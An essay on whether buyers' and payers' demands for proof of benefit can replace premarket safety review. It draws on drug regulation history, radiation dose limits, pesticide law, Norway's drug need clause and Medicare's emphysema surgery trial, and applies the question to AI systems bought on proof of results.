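# Can requirements to prove benefit substitute for requirements to prove safety?

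## Who asks for proof of benefit and who asks for proof of safety

A benefit requirement obliges someone to show that a product improves a stated outcome before anyone buys, pays for or adopts it. A safety requirement obliges someone to look for a product's harms, and show that they are acceptable, before anyone sells or uses it. Medicine has had both long enough for institutions to develop around each. Health insurers, government departments and companies that buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly ask sellers to prove benefit, for example that a system shortens waiting times or lowers patients' blood pressure. It is an open question whether a product that passes such a test has also passed a screen for hidden harm, meaning harm that the evidence for its benefit does not reveal.

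### The regulator and the payer

A company with a new medicine usually needs two separate bodies to agree. One is the regulator, which decides whether the company may sell it. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the section of the U.S. Code on *New drugs* forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Examining a product before it goes on sale is called premarket review. The FDA also regulates medical devices, from pacemakers to diagnostic software, under separate rules that let many low-risk devices go on sale without any review.

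A payer, which is a public or private insurer or a health service, then decides what care it will pay for. Payers include Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and England's National Health Service. A drug can be legal to sell and still reach few patients because no payer covers it.

Many payers take advice from a health technology assessment (HTA), a formal review of a treatment's or device's effects and costs. In England, a standing body called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does these reviews. Assessors there and in several other countries measure effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. If a cancer drug gives a patient four more years at three-quarters of full health, the gain is three QALYs. If the drug also causes nausea that reduces those years to half of full health,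 the gain falls to two. QALYs put gains and harms on one scale, provided somebody has measured the harms.

EUPATI, a European organisation that trains patients in how drug development works, compares regulators with HTA bodies in its teaching material. The regulator asks whether the product does more good than harm for patients with the condition in question, and whether it should be on the market. The HTA body asks whether the product offers useful benefits to patients in a particular health system, compared with what doctors there most commonly use, and whether those benefits justify the cost. Both want evidence of safety. Regulators also want proof of manufacturing quality and of efficacy, which is roughly whether the product works under trial conditions. HTA bodies also want proof of effectiveness, which is whether it works in ordinary care, along with economic, organisational and ethical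 evidence.

The regulator weighs a product's benefits against its harms, and the payer's advisers review its safety again, so the two roles don't divide neatly into safety and benefit. But the advisers normally see products only after a regulator has rejected those it judged too dangerous, and their methods developed with that screening in place.

### The evidence they ask for

Both bodies put most trust in the randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who goes into a comparison group. Junod describes an early and famous case in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history of the agency's part in drug testing. After the Second World War, the British statistician A. Bradford Hill had to test the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, and Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone. The shortage justified random assignment. Random assignment also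 removed a familiar bias, because doctors left to choose tend to give an experimental drug to their healthier patients, which makes it look more effective than it is. Hill's results, published in 1948, showed conclusively that streptomycin worked.

Trials often measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the result people care about. A trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure, which is quick to take, because the strokes the drug should prevent may be years away. Trial staff also record adverse events, which are any unwanted occurrences during use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A volunteer's fall downstairs during a sleeping-pill trial is an adverse event even if a loose carpet caused it.

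Outside medicine, the nearest thing to a payer is a purchasing department, which handles procurement (choosing and buying goods and services) for a government or company. A tax office, for example, sets a benefit requirement when it invites bids for an AI system to answer taxpayers' letters and accepts only systems that get a set share of the answers right.

### Safety in 1938

American drug law adopted a safety requirement before a benefit requirement. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set penalties for adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require review before sale. In 1911, in a case about a product labelled Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court held that the Act did not prohibit false claims of a cure. In response, Congress banned false therapeutic claims in 1912, but only where the seller intended to defraud.

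Junod shows how little that achieved with the case of Banbar, a "cure" for diabetes made of milk sugar and horsetail. Diabetics were taking it instead of insulin. When the FDA seized the product in the mid-1930s, the maker produced letters of thanks from customers. Officials paired a selection of the letters with their writers' death certificates, which listed diabetes as the cause of death. The maker still won, because the court did not find that he had meant to deceive. Banbar was dangerous mainly because it did not work, and any serious requirement to prove benefit would have stopped it.

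The disaster that changed the law, by contrast, involved a drug that worked. Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a deadly poison normally used as an antifreeze. As Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments. Many of the patients who died were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents*, a scholarly history of the episode, gives the death toll as 105.

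Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the stock only because "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no case if the company had called it a "solution". Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Doctors already had good evidence that sulfanilamide worked, but that evidence did not cover the solvent.

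The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA safety data, including "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", before marketing a new drug. The requirement was fairly weak, because a company could sell the drug if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180. The Act did not require proof that a drug worked. According to Hobæk and Lie (2019), in *Less Is More*, American officials had tried and failed to include that requirement too, looking to Sweden and Norway for models. Norway's 1938 law also required drugs to be "needed".

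Junod reports that officials kept many worthless products for cancer and diabetes off the market by deeming them "unsafe" under the new Act. Judging by Banbar, they probably reasoned that a useless drug for a fatal disease kills patients who take it instead of a useful one. That argument would have been much harder to make against a useless remedy for a milder condition.

### Effectiveness in 1962

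The push for an effectiveness rule began with concern about drug prices. In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry because, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he thought patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising was misleading them. The industry defended its prices by citing the cost of research, which led senators to examine that research. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later described what companies had been submitting. A company doctor would hand out samples, and a physician would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine.

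Kefauver's legislation made slow progress until the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, was used for morning sickness among other things, and it caused severe malformations in the babies of women who took it early in pregnancy. Hobæk and Lie put the number of affected babies at more than 10,000 worldwide. The drug never went on sale in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused the application because the safety data were insufficient and more anecdotal than clinical. The company had still sent samples to about 1,200 American physicians, and the FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country. Kefauver reintroduced his legislation with provisions drafted by the FDA, both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962.

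A safety disaster had thus led to a requirement to prove benefit, even though a trial showing that adults slept better on thalidomide would have provided no evidence about its effects on their unborn children. The safety requirement of 1938, as applied by one stubborn reviewer, kept the drug off the American market, and Ballentine gives the 1938 Act the credit. The effectiveness rule addressed Kefauver's older complaint about expensive medicines that did little, but it got the votes to pass because of thalidomide. The new law also did a good deal for safety directly. It let the government demand animal tests before human trials, made companies report on experience with drugs already on sale, and ended the arrangement under which a drug could be sold if the FDA raised no objection.

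The *Drug Amendments of 1962* require the government to refuse a new drug on any one of six grounds. Three concern safety: the company did not test the drug adequately, the tests show it to be unsafe or fail to show it to be safe, or there is too little information to tell. Another ground concerns effectiveness. The government must refuse the drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it does what the company claims when patients use it as the label directs. The Act defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and FDA regulations later ruled out uncontrolled studies.

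Under that formula, the company chooses which effect it has to prove, because it writes the proposed label. Junod adds that a new drug did not have to be better than those already on the market, and that lawyers took the phrase "substantial evidence" as a sign that Congress did not want a very high standard.

Congress also ordered the FDA to review every drug it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962 for evidence that it worked. Thirty panels of outside experts reviewed the drugs, and the agency then spent years removing the ones they had found ineffective. Legislators plainly did not assume that a drug approved as safe was also effective. They kept the safety requirement when they added the new one, so they did not accept proof of benefit as proof of safety either.

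### The fourth hurdle

By the later twentieth century, a drug maker in most rich countries had to show a regulator that its product was made to a consistent quality, acceptably safe and efficacious. When payers began to demand evidence of cost-effectiveness as well, people in the industry called this the "fourth hurdle". Kahveci et al. (2018) use the term in this sense, distinguishing the three requirements for permission to market a drug from the assessment of cost-effectiveness, which is often a payer's condition for reimbursement. The fourth hurdle is in some ways the more demanding test of benefit, because a regulator may approve a drug that beats a placebo, while a payer that already covers a cheaper drug that does the same job may see little reason to pay for the new one.

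The two stages have since become less separate. *Blurring the boundaries between regulatory approval and HTAs*, in the trade publication SRA, describes assessments of relative value moving closer to the approval process. But payers' demand for proof of benefit developed as an addition to a safety review, and there is little experience in medicine of relying on a payer's test alone.

### AI systems that skip the first three

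Most AI systems sold in the United States face no premarket safety review. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets out a voluntary federal process for reviewing the most capable models. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the process covers models based on their capacity for cyberattack and similar work, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order disclaims any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House finalised its testing framework in August. It had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for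 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such requirements are less strict than requiring a regulator's approval before sale.

Several proposals would add safety requirements. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing and for evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and another bill would make laboratories obtain a federal permit for work on advanced AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That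 Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). These proposals are aimed at the most advanced systems, so a tutoring program that a school district buys, or a tool that sorts insurance claims, might well fall outside all of them. Its developer may have tested it carefully, but the buyer's demand for results may be the only test anyone else imposes before people use it.

Medical devices are the main exception. AI software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a device and need FDA review, although the agency has offered to relax this requirement for some products in Medicare's ACCESS model, which pays for measured results. The FDA is still working out how to review devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking the public how it should assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor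 them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

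## What "benefit" and "safety" mean, and the argument that one can replace the other

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and the supplier shows that the average wait has fallen from four hours to three. The hospital has proof of benefit, but it may still know very little about whether the system is safe. How much it knows depends on what "benefit" and "safety" mean.

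### Four things called benefit

The narrowest meaning of "benefit" is improvement in one outcome, here the length of the wait. American drug law uses "effective" this way. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a drug is effective if, by objective measures, it fulfils its sponsor's claims of longer life, better physical condition or less pain, even if it does nothing else well.

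Improvement over existing alternatives is usually harder to show. If two more nurses would have cut the wait to two and a half hours for the same money, the AI system is worse than an option the hospital already had. The "better than today" standard, which comes up again with Medicare's payments for AI, compares a system only with current care, so it is easy to meet where current care is poor.

Return on investment measures only the buyer's money. If the system costs $200,000 a year and lets the hospital treat enough extra patients to earn $500,000, the return is excellent. A harm reduces the return only if it costs the hospital money, for example through a lawsuit. If the system sends a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, he dies, and his family never learns why, the return stays the same.

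Net benefit is all of a product's good effects minus all of its bad effects, for everyone affected, including the man in the queue and anyone outside the hospital whom the system harms. Only net benefit subtracts every harm by definition. But the AI system could have a positive net benefit and still be a worse choice than the nurses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice underlies most national radiation rules, recommended in 2007 that activities exposing people to radiation should have a positive net benefit. It didn't ask that they also be the best option, because it thought that searching for the best alternative went beyond a radiation authority's job.

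### Two meanings of safe

*Rutherford* concerned Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy related to a substance in fruit kernels. Terminally ill patients and their spouses sued for access to it. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safety" and "effectiveness" had no sensible application to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Marshall wrote that few if any drugs are safe for everyone in all circumstances, so the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected gain justifies the risk. He cited a 1941 statement by the head of the agency's drug division, made three years after Congress passed the safety requirement. He added that a drug is unsafe for the terminally ill, as for anyone else, if the possibility of benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure.

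A product that meets this standard is safe on balance. Judging safety in this sense requires some idea of the benefit, so a cancer drug with severe side effects can pass, while a harmless drug with no benefit can fail. The trial court had found Laetrile non-toxic in proper doses, but the Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning that had led officials to call useless cancer remedies "unsafe" under the 1938 Act. It added that doctors often cannot tell which patients are terminal until afterwards.

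American drug law therefore treats weighing a drug's benefits against its harms as part of judging its safety. Proof of effectiveness covers only the benefits the sponsor claims, so it provides just one side of this comparison.

"Safe" can also mean that a product's harms stay below a fixed limit, whatever its benefit. Radiation limits work this way, so a power company isn't allowed a higher limit for generating more electricity. ICRP recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from planned, regulated sources such as nuclear power stations. The millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, and one extra millisievert is a marginal addition to what people receive from nature. For workers, the recommended limit is 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50.

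Doses below these limits may still carry some risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) that no dose is entirely free of risk. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also concluded that current science does not support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. When the NRC revised its limits in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of fatal cancer from radiation roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. That comparison does not include the value of what the workers produce.

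### The substitution argument

A buyer who accepts proof of benefit and sees no need for a separate safety requirement has to believe something like this:

1. Serious harms lower the outcome that the study measures.
2. The study is large and long enough to show them.
3. The people whom the product harms are among those the study measures.
4. The product in use is the product that the study tested, and it behaves as it did in the test.
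5. The body demanding the evidence refuses the product when its harms outweigh its gains.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. Write gᵢ for the good that the product does to person i, and hᵢ for the harm, both in quality-adjusted life years. Net benefit is then

N = Σ(gᵢ − hᵢ),

added up over everyone the product affects. If harms lower the measured outcome, the result of the study already has the h terms subtracted. If the study includes the people who suffer those harms, the sum leaves nobody out, and if it is large and long enough, its estimate will be close to the true N. The match between the tested product and the one in use carries that estimate over to ordinary life. Finally, a body that refuses products whose harms outweigh their gains will not accept one with a negative N. Any product that passes does more good than harm, which is roughly what the Supreme Court meant by safe.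 A separate inquiry into whether the product was safe on balance would only repeat the work.

The argument works only if each harm lowers the outcome by about as much as the harm matters. Suppose the hospital measures the share of patients whom doctors see within four hours. A death in the waiting room lowers that share by no more than a patient with a sprained ankle who waits five hours. QALYs, unlike waiting times, are an attempt to count harms according to their importance.

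The argument also needs all five premises to be true. A buyer who was 90% confident of each, for independent reasons, would be only 59% confident of all five. If any premise fails, proof of benefit no longer shows that the product is safe, though the product may still be harmless. The third premise would have failed for thalidomide, and the fourth did fail for the sulfanilamide elixir.

Even a perfect proof of net benefit does not establish safety in the other sense. Suppose a treatment gives 1,000 patients a tenth of a QALY each, for a total gain of 100. It also kills four of them, who lose 20 QALYs each, for a total loss of 80. The treatment passes a net-benefit test because it gains 20 QALYs overall. But its risk of death is four in 1,000, so it fails a rule that caps that risk at one in 1,000. The net benefit would be the same if nobody died and the loss were spread evenly, at 0.08 of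 a QALY per patient, so net benefit alone is not enough to determine whether a treatment breaks the rule.

### Radiation protection keeps both tests

ICRP's system for protecting people from radiation includes a net-benefit test and a fixed limit. Under the principle of justification, any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Dose limits cap the total dose one person may receive from all regulated sources. The system also requires optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable given economic and social factors, a rule known in the United States as ALARA.

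The justification test includes costs and risks unrelated to radiation, and governments usually make the judgment. They look for an overall benefit to society but, in ICRP's words, "not necessarily to each individual". The IAEA says that somebody can still bear an unacceptable risk even when an activity has an overall benefit and its operator has reduced doses as far as is reasonable. Regulators therefore have to enforce limits as well.

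Limits cannot replace justification either. ICRP regards deliberately adding radioactive substances to toys, cosmetics or jewellery as unjustified without further analysis, unless the circumstances are exceptional. A manufacturer could not justify a radioactive necklace by showing that it delivers a dose well under 1 mSv a year.

How strict the rules are depends partly on who benefits. Besides the overall limits, ICRP recommends that planners set a ceiling for each source of radiation. The ceiling is 1 mSv a year or less for people who get little or no benefit, such as a power station's neighbours, but can be as high as 20 mSv for people who do benefit, such as the station's staff. Patients have no dose limit. Someone having radiotherapy bears most of the risk and receives most of the benefit, and ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that limits for patients would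 often do more harm than good. Doctors are supposed to weigh benefit against risk for each patient instead. Informed volunteers may also exceed the normal limits to save lives in an emergency, so the limits do not always apply regardless of benefit.

American policy has changed recently, but it has not adopted a single test. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with set actions that depend on the size of a worker's potential dose. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the Energy Department had already stopped using the principle. The NRC's proposal keeps the basic dose limits but would allow case-by-case variances from the public limit and let some workers exceed an annual limit if they stay within a multi-year one. President Trump had ordered the agency to reconsider ALARA and to consider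 relying on fixed limits, so the reform gives limits a larger role.

### Pesticide law leaves benefit to the buyer

Pesticide regulation shows that a government can review safety while asking for little proof of benefit. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must send test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency uses the data to decide whether the product poses an unreasonable risk to human health or the environment (Hutton 2005). The statute also requires the agency to consider whether the product does what its label claims. But in 1978, Congress let the agency waive the data on effectiveness and register a pesticide without deciding whether it works as claimed. The agency has since waived these data for many products.

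According to the EPA, the legislative history shows that Congress thought existing arrangements dealt adequately with the performance of agricultural pesticides. A farmer will switch products next year if he sees that the beetles survived. He has less reason to look for harm to people who eat the crop, and he can't see what the residue does to them. The exceptions to the waiver fit this explanation. The regulation, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, still requires performance data for products that claim to control microorganisms that threaten human health and that people can't readily detect. A hospital cleaner, for example, can't see whether a disinfectant has worked. In a later rule, the EPA (2022) also set data requirements for claims against certain other pests.

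Congress thus left buyers to judge what they could see for themselves and had a regulator check what they couldn't. The arrangement is nearly the opposite when a school district buys an AI tutor on proof of better test scores, without a safety review. The district checks the result it wants, which it already had reason to do, and nobody else is responsible for looking for harm.

Pesticide law does not completely separate safety from benefit. The agency's data rules, in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, refer to judgments about the "risks and benefits" of pesticides. Whether a risk is unreasonable presumably depends in part on the product's benefits. When the agency waives performance data, it can review a product's safety without proof that the product works, but it still has to assume some benefit to judge the product safe on balance.

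### Should net benefit be the only test?

The argument for relying on net benefit alone starts from the harm that safety limits can do. An AI system for reading scans might prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 20 by missing cancers that a radiologist would have found. If a rule on missed cancers kept it off the market, 280 more people would die each year. The people it would have saved matter as much as the 20, even though nobody could identify them. A regulator may find it easier to refuse the system, because the families of the 20 would know whom to blame, but a net-benefit test would require the regulator to count both groups.

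ICRP accepts this reasoning for patients, and the NRC used a similar argument in its case against ALARA. It argued that licensees, the organisations it permits to use radioactive materials, had often kept reducing doses that were already very low, without a reasonable stopping point. It wrote that such caution can "significantly undervalue the benefits of activities", sometimes at great economic cost. Many licensees were spending far more per unit of dose avoided than the value set in the agency's own guidance.

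This is evidence against endless reduction below a limit, and much weaker evidence against having a limit. Even the cost of endless reduction looks modest, since the NRC estimated in its draft analysis that the whole package would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The agency added that it could not quantify every benefit, and the estimate might not account for reactors that nobody builds because of the rules.

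People who bear a risk without sharing the gain have a good objection to relying on a net-benefit test alone. A family living beside a reactor may get no more from it than a family 300 kilometres away, and a net benefit to the country gives the nearer family no particular reason to accept a higher chance of cancer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes a similar complaint, noting that under the standard model any dose can cause harm. Defenders of a single test can answer that those who gain could compensate those who lose, but money is poor compensation for a fatal cancer, and a net-benefit test does not require anyone to pay it.

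Limits also address harm that adds up across products, which product-by-product tests miss. Roger Clarke, as chairman of ICRP, distinguished controls on a single source of radiation from limits on what one person receives from all controlled sources. Ten facilities might each do more good than harm and still give the same neighbour an unacceptable total dose. Something similar could happen to a person who applies for a job, a loan and a flat through automated screening systems. Each system might make few mistakes overall, but all three might reject him because of the same unusual work history.

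Limits also have a practical advantage, because a regulator can compare a worker's dose with a limit without knowing what the work is worth. A net-benefit test depends on an estimate of the gains, which the seller often knows the most about and has the strongest motive to exaggerate. If the estimate is wrong, a limit still offers some protection.

None of this makes a fixed limit right for every product. A net-benefit test is most convincing when the same person takes the risk and gets the gain, understands both, and can refuse, as with many medical treatments. It is much less convincing for a tool that sorts insurance claims, because the insurer keeps the savings while a customer whose valid claim is rejected by the tool bears the loss and may never have known about the tool.

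## How a demand for benefit can keep harmful products out

A benefit requirement may prevent a good deal of harm even if the substitution argument fails as a proof. A payer or health ministry that asks only for proof of benefit will turn many products away, including some that would have hurt people. The studies that sellers run to prove benefit can also reveal harms the sellers did not want to show.

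### Four routes

The simplest way a demand for benefit can keep harmful products out is by reducing the number of products that reach users. Suppose companies apply to sell 100 new drugs, and ten are dangerous in ways that nobody has noticed. An authority refuses 40 of the 100 because they offer nothing that existing drugs don't. Even if it has no idea which drugs are dangerous, it will on average refuse four of the ten. That leaves six dangerous drugs among the 60 on sale, which is the same proportion as before, but patients will come across fewer of them. The proportion also falls if dangerous drugs are less likely than others to show a benefit. Most patients who would have taken a refused drug will take an older one instead, which is an advantage as long as doctors know the older drug's faults.

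The demand for benefit also keeps 36 harmless drugs off the market. That loss is small only if the authority was right that these drugs added little.

A trial run to prove benefit also produces a record of any harm. Staff see the patients regularly and write down adverse events, and the comparison group shows how many of those events would have happened anyway. Letters from satisfied customers, like those for Banbar, provide neither a record of adverse events nor a comparison group.

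Some trial outcomes include harm automatically. Suppose a heart drug prevents 30 fatal heart attacks among 1,000 patients but kills 10 others through liver failure. A trial that counts only deaths from heart disease will show 30 fewer deaths, while one that counts deaths from any cause will show 20 fewer, even if nobody running it had considered liver damage. When all deaths are counted, serious harms reduce the measured benefit, as the substitution argument assumes, provided they are fatal and happen before the trial ends.

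Finally, a regulator can approve a product for a few years and then make the seller apply again. The seller then has to make the case for keeping the product, whereas ordinarily the regulator has to make the case for removing it. By then, doctors may have used the product on far more patients than the trials included. The new application may fail because harms have come to light or because a better product has become available.

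### Norway's need clause

Norway ran a system of this kind for half a century. Its officials had approved manufactured drugs before sale since 1928. A 1938 revision of the law added that a drug must be needed, and this "need clause" took effect in 1941. Hobæk and Lie, who studied the health authorities' archives, found that the law never defined need. In practice, a new drug had to treat a condition that the drugs already on sale did not, or work better or cost less than they did. Legislators wanted protection from a "flood of bogus drugs" and did not list safety among the original criteria.

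Under Norway's medical need clause, officials first asked whether a drug was needed, and if they saw no need, they evaluated it no further (Brooks and Geyer, 2016, *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*). They could therefore keep a dangerous drug out without discovering that it was dangerous. Between 1981 and 1983 they rejected about 40% of applications. The clause played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. Norway had around 2,200 products on the market, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000.

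A short list of drugs may itself have made prescribing safer. Officials wanted the complete drug manual to fit in the pocket of a doctor's white coat, so that doctors would know the drugs they prescribed. Brooks and Geyer report that in 2013, long after the clause had ended, the Norwegian Medicines Agency blamed several prescribing errors on the number of easily confused new treatments.

The arthritis drug benoxaprofen and the blood pressure drug ticrynafen went on sale in other countries and later came off the market because of their adverse effects. Neither ever went on sale in Norway. Brooks and Geyer cite observers who credit the country's strict conditions, but those conditions included more than the need clause, and it isn't clear which of them kept the two drugs out. Two cases also can't show how often Norway avoided a harmful drug compared with how often it went without a useful one.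 Several evaluations found that the clause caused no significant delay for important new drugs, because officials spent less time on other drugs and could deal with the important ones faster. At least one of the evaluators, Jøldal, was a senior official in the system he was evaluating.

Approvals lasted five years. To renew one, a company had to satisfy officials again about its drug's quality, safety, efficacy and need. Some of the experts whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed thought losing this limit did more damage than any other change made when the system ended. One complained that drugs are now "only updated or superseded" and never removed. These are informed opinions, but a count of the harmful drugs Norway removed at the five-year mark would be better evidence.

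Officials also used the clause against antibiotic resistance. Resistance is a third-party harm, which means it can fall on people who neither bought nor used the product. Each use of an antibiotic gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, and they may later cause an untreatable infection in someone who never took the drug. A trial of the antibiotic would mostly show whether it cured the patients who took it.

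Between 1965 and 1971 Norway registered three cephalosporins, members of a large family of antibiotics. By 1979 officials had refused at least ten others for lack of need, and the drug manual still listed only those three. The officials worried that doctors would prescribe these convenient, broadly active drugs where a narrower one would do. A company therefore had to show that its cephalosporin would be the best choice in some situation, compared with every other antibiotic on sale. The drug agency's experts repeatedly answered that penicillin was better. Cephalosporins remained marginal in Norway even as they became common in other countries.

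Norway has historically had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and Hobæk and Lie think the system is partly responsible. The size of its effect is hard to judge because antibiotic use kept falling between 2000 and 2010, well after the clause had ended, although the clause may have created cautious habits that persisted. The policy also depended on how officials defined need. If they had asked only whether each cephalosporin cured infections, they would have had no reason to refuse the effective ones.

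Norway is weak evidence for dropping safety review, because its officials continued to review safety. They came to assess safety and efficacy when deciding whether a drug was "medically justified", and one history that Brooks and Geyer quote describes safety as the main focus in the 1960s. A drug that met a need still had to pass this assessment.

Doctors could also get round the clause by applying for a special licence to prescribe an unapproved drug. Officials refused very few applications, and in 1977 they granted 16,000. Drugs prescribed this way accounted for 2.4% of national drug spending that year, but as much as 20% in some large regional hospitals. Brooks and Geyer suggest that Norway may have been "free-riding" on its neighbours' looser rules, since a short list of approved drugs is easier to accept when doctors can order others from abroad.

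Norway may have depended on other countries for evidence about new drugs. The dangers of benoxaprofen and ticrynafen were discovered because patients elsewhere took them. Norwegian officials could see how a new drug fared abroad before deciding whether Norway needed it, but they would have had much less evidence if every country had waited.

The clause lapsed in January 1994, after Norway agreed to join the European single market, whose rules allowed drug regulators to consider only quality, safety and efficacy. Some experts expected the number of products to rise from 2,200 to 3,000 or 4,000 within a few years. The market grew more gradually, although regulators approved more drugs that resembled existing ones. Hospitals and payers took over much of the selection, judging a drug's value separately after the regulator had reviewed it, as is common elsewhere.

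### Medicare's doubts about lung surgery

Medicare's experience with lung-volume-reduction surgery, an operation for emphysema, comes closer to showing how a benefit requirement works alone, because the FDA approves drugs and devices but not surgical techniques. Surgeons remove damaged lung tissue to help the remaining lung work better. According to Duke Health, Medicare claims for the operation rose from between 200 and 300 in 1992 to more than 2,000 in 1995.

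Medicare officials studied 711 consecutive claims for lung volume reduction surgery and found that 26% of the patients had died within a year, far more than the medical literature had reported. But these patients had already been very ill. *What is Lung Volume Reduction Surgery*, the government's own account, explains that without a control group, nobody could tell whether the operation or the disease was responsible. Medicare stopped paying for the surgery in January 1996. That April its parent agency, the Health Care Financing Administration, announced a randomised trial with the National Institutes of Health, in which Medicare would pay for participants' care.

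Everyone in the National Emphysema Treatment Trial first went through a programme of exercise and rehabilitation. The investigators then randomly assigned patients to surgery or continued medical treatment, and an independent board monitored the results as they came in. By June 2001 the trial had enrolled 1,033 patients, and the data showed that surgery greatly increased the risk of death for some of them. *Patients at high risk of death after lung-volume-reduction surgery* (2001) describes this group, who had very poor lung function and either evenly spread damage or a very low capacity to transfer gas into the blood. Of the 69 such patients assigned to surgery, 16% died within 30 days of the operation, compared with none of the 70 who received medical treatment over the equivalent period. Over the whole follow-up, the surgical patients died at about four times the rate of the others, and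 the survivors' quality of life was much the same as that of patients who had not had surgery.

The trial counted deaths from any cause. *Management of Refractory Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, a later review, notes that mortality at two years did not differ between surgery and medical treatment across the whole trial. But *Update on Pharmaceutical and Minimally Invasive Management Strategies* reports that 7.9% of all surgical patients had died within 90 days, compared with 1.3% of patients given medical treatment. A payer that compared only the two-year totals could have concluded that surgery was no more dangerous than medical treatment. Somebody had to examine when people died and what they had in common to find the patients most at risk.

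In 2003 Medicare announced that it would cover the operation for patients whom the trial's results suggested it would help. By then there was little demand. Medicare patients filed only 458 claims between January 2004 and September 2005, California Healthline reports, and doctors and patients who had seen the death rates seem to have lost enthusiasm. *Expanding Lung Volume Reduction Surgery Indications* reports that some centres now operate on carefully selected patients outside the trial's criteria, so its exclusions may have been somewhat too broad.

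This is probably the best single case for substitution, because a payer's demand for proof of benefit protected patients whom no regulator was protecting. But Medicare's officials were already worried about safety when they made the demand, because so many patients in their own records had died. They also made it only after surgeons had performed the operation on thousands of people.

### What larger trials revealed

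Drug companies usually test a product in phases. A phase 2 trial typically involves a few hundred patients and often measures laboratory values or other surrogate outcomes. A phase 3 trial is larger and longer, and generally measures how patients feel, function or survive. Companies run phase 3 trials largely because American law has required proof of effectiveness since 1962.

The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase 2 but did less well in larger phase 3 trials. The phase 3 trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven.

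The seven double failures suggest that a test of benefit can catch harm. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol. But in a phase 3 trial that measured heart attacks, strokes and similar events in over 15,000 patients, those on torcetrapib were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die from any cause than those on a placebo. The trial ended three years early. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, lowered the blood level of a protein that many researchers link to the disease. In phase 3, patients who took it declined faster than those on a placebo and had at least double the risk of skin cancer.

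In both trials the drug worsened the outcome it was supposed to improve, so it could not have passed an honest test of benefit on that outcome. But semagacestat's effect on skin cancer had nothing to do with memory, and it came to light because staff recorded adverse events.

Products that fail because they don't work can also harm people. Brivanib, a liver cancer drug, is one of the 14 products the FDA listed as failures of effectiveness. Patients who took it survived for a median of 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months on the existing drug, and they had more fatigue, nausea and high blood pressure. Rejecting such a drug for lack of benefit spares patients its side effects, even if nobody classes it as unsafe.

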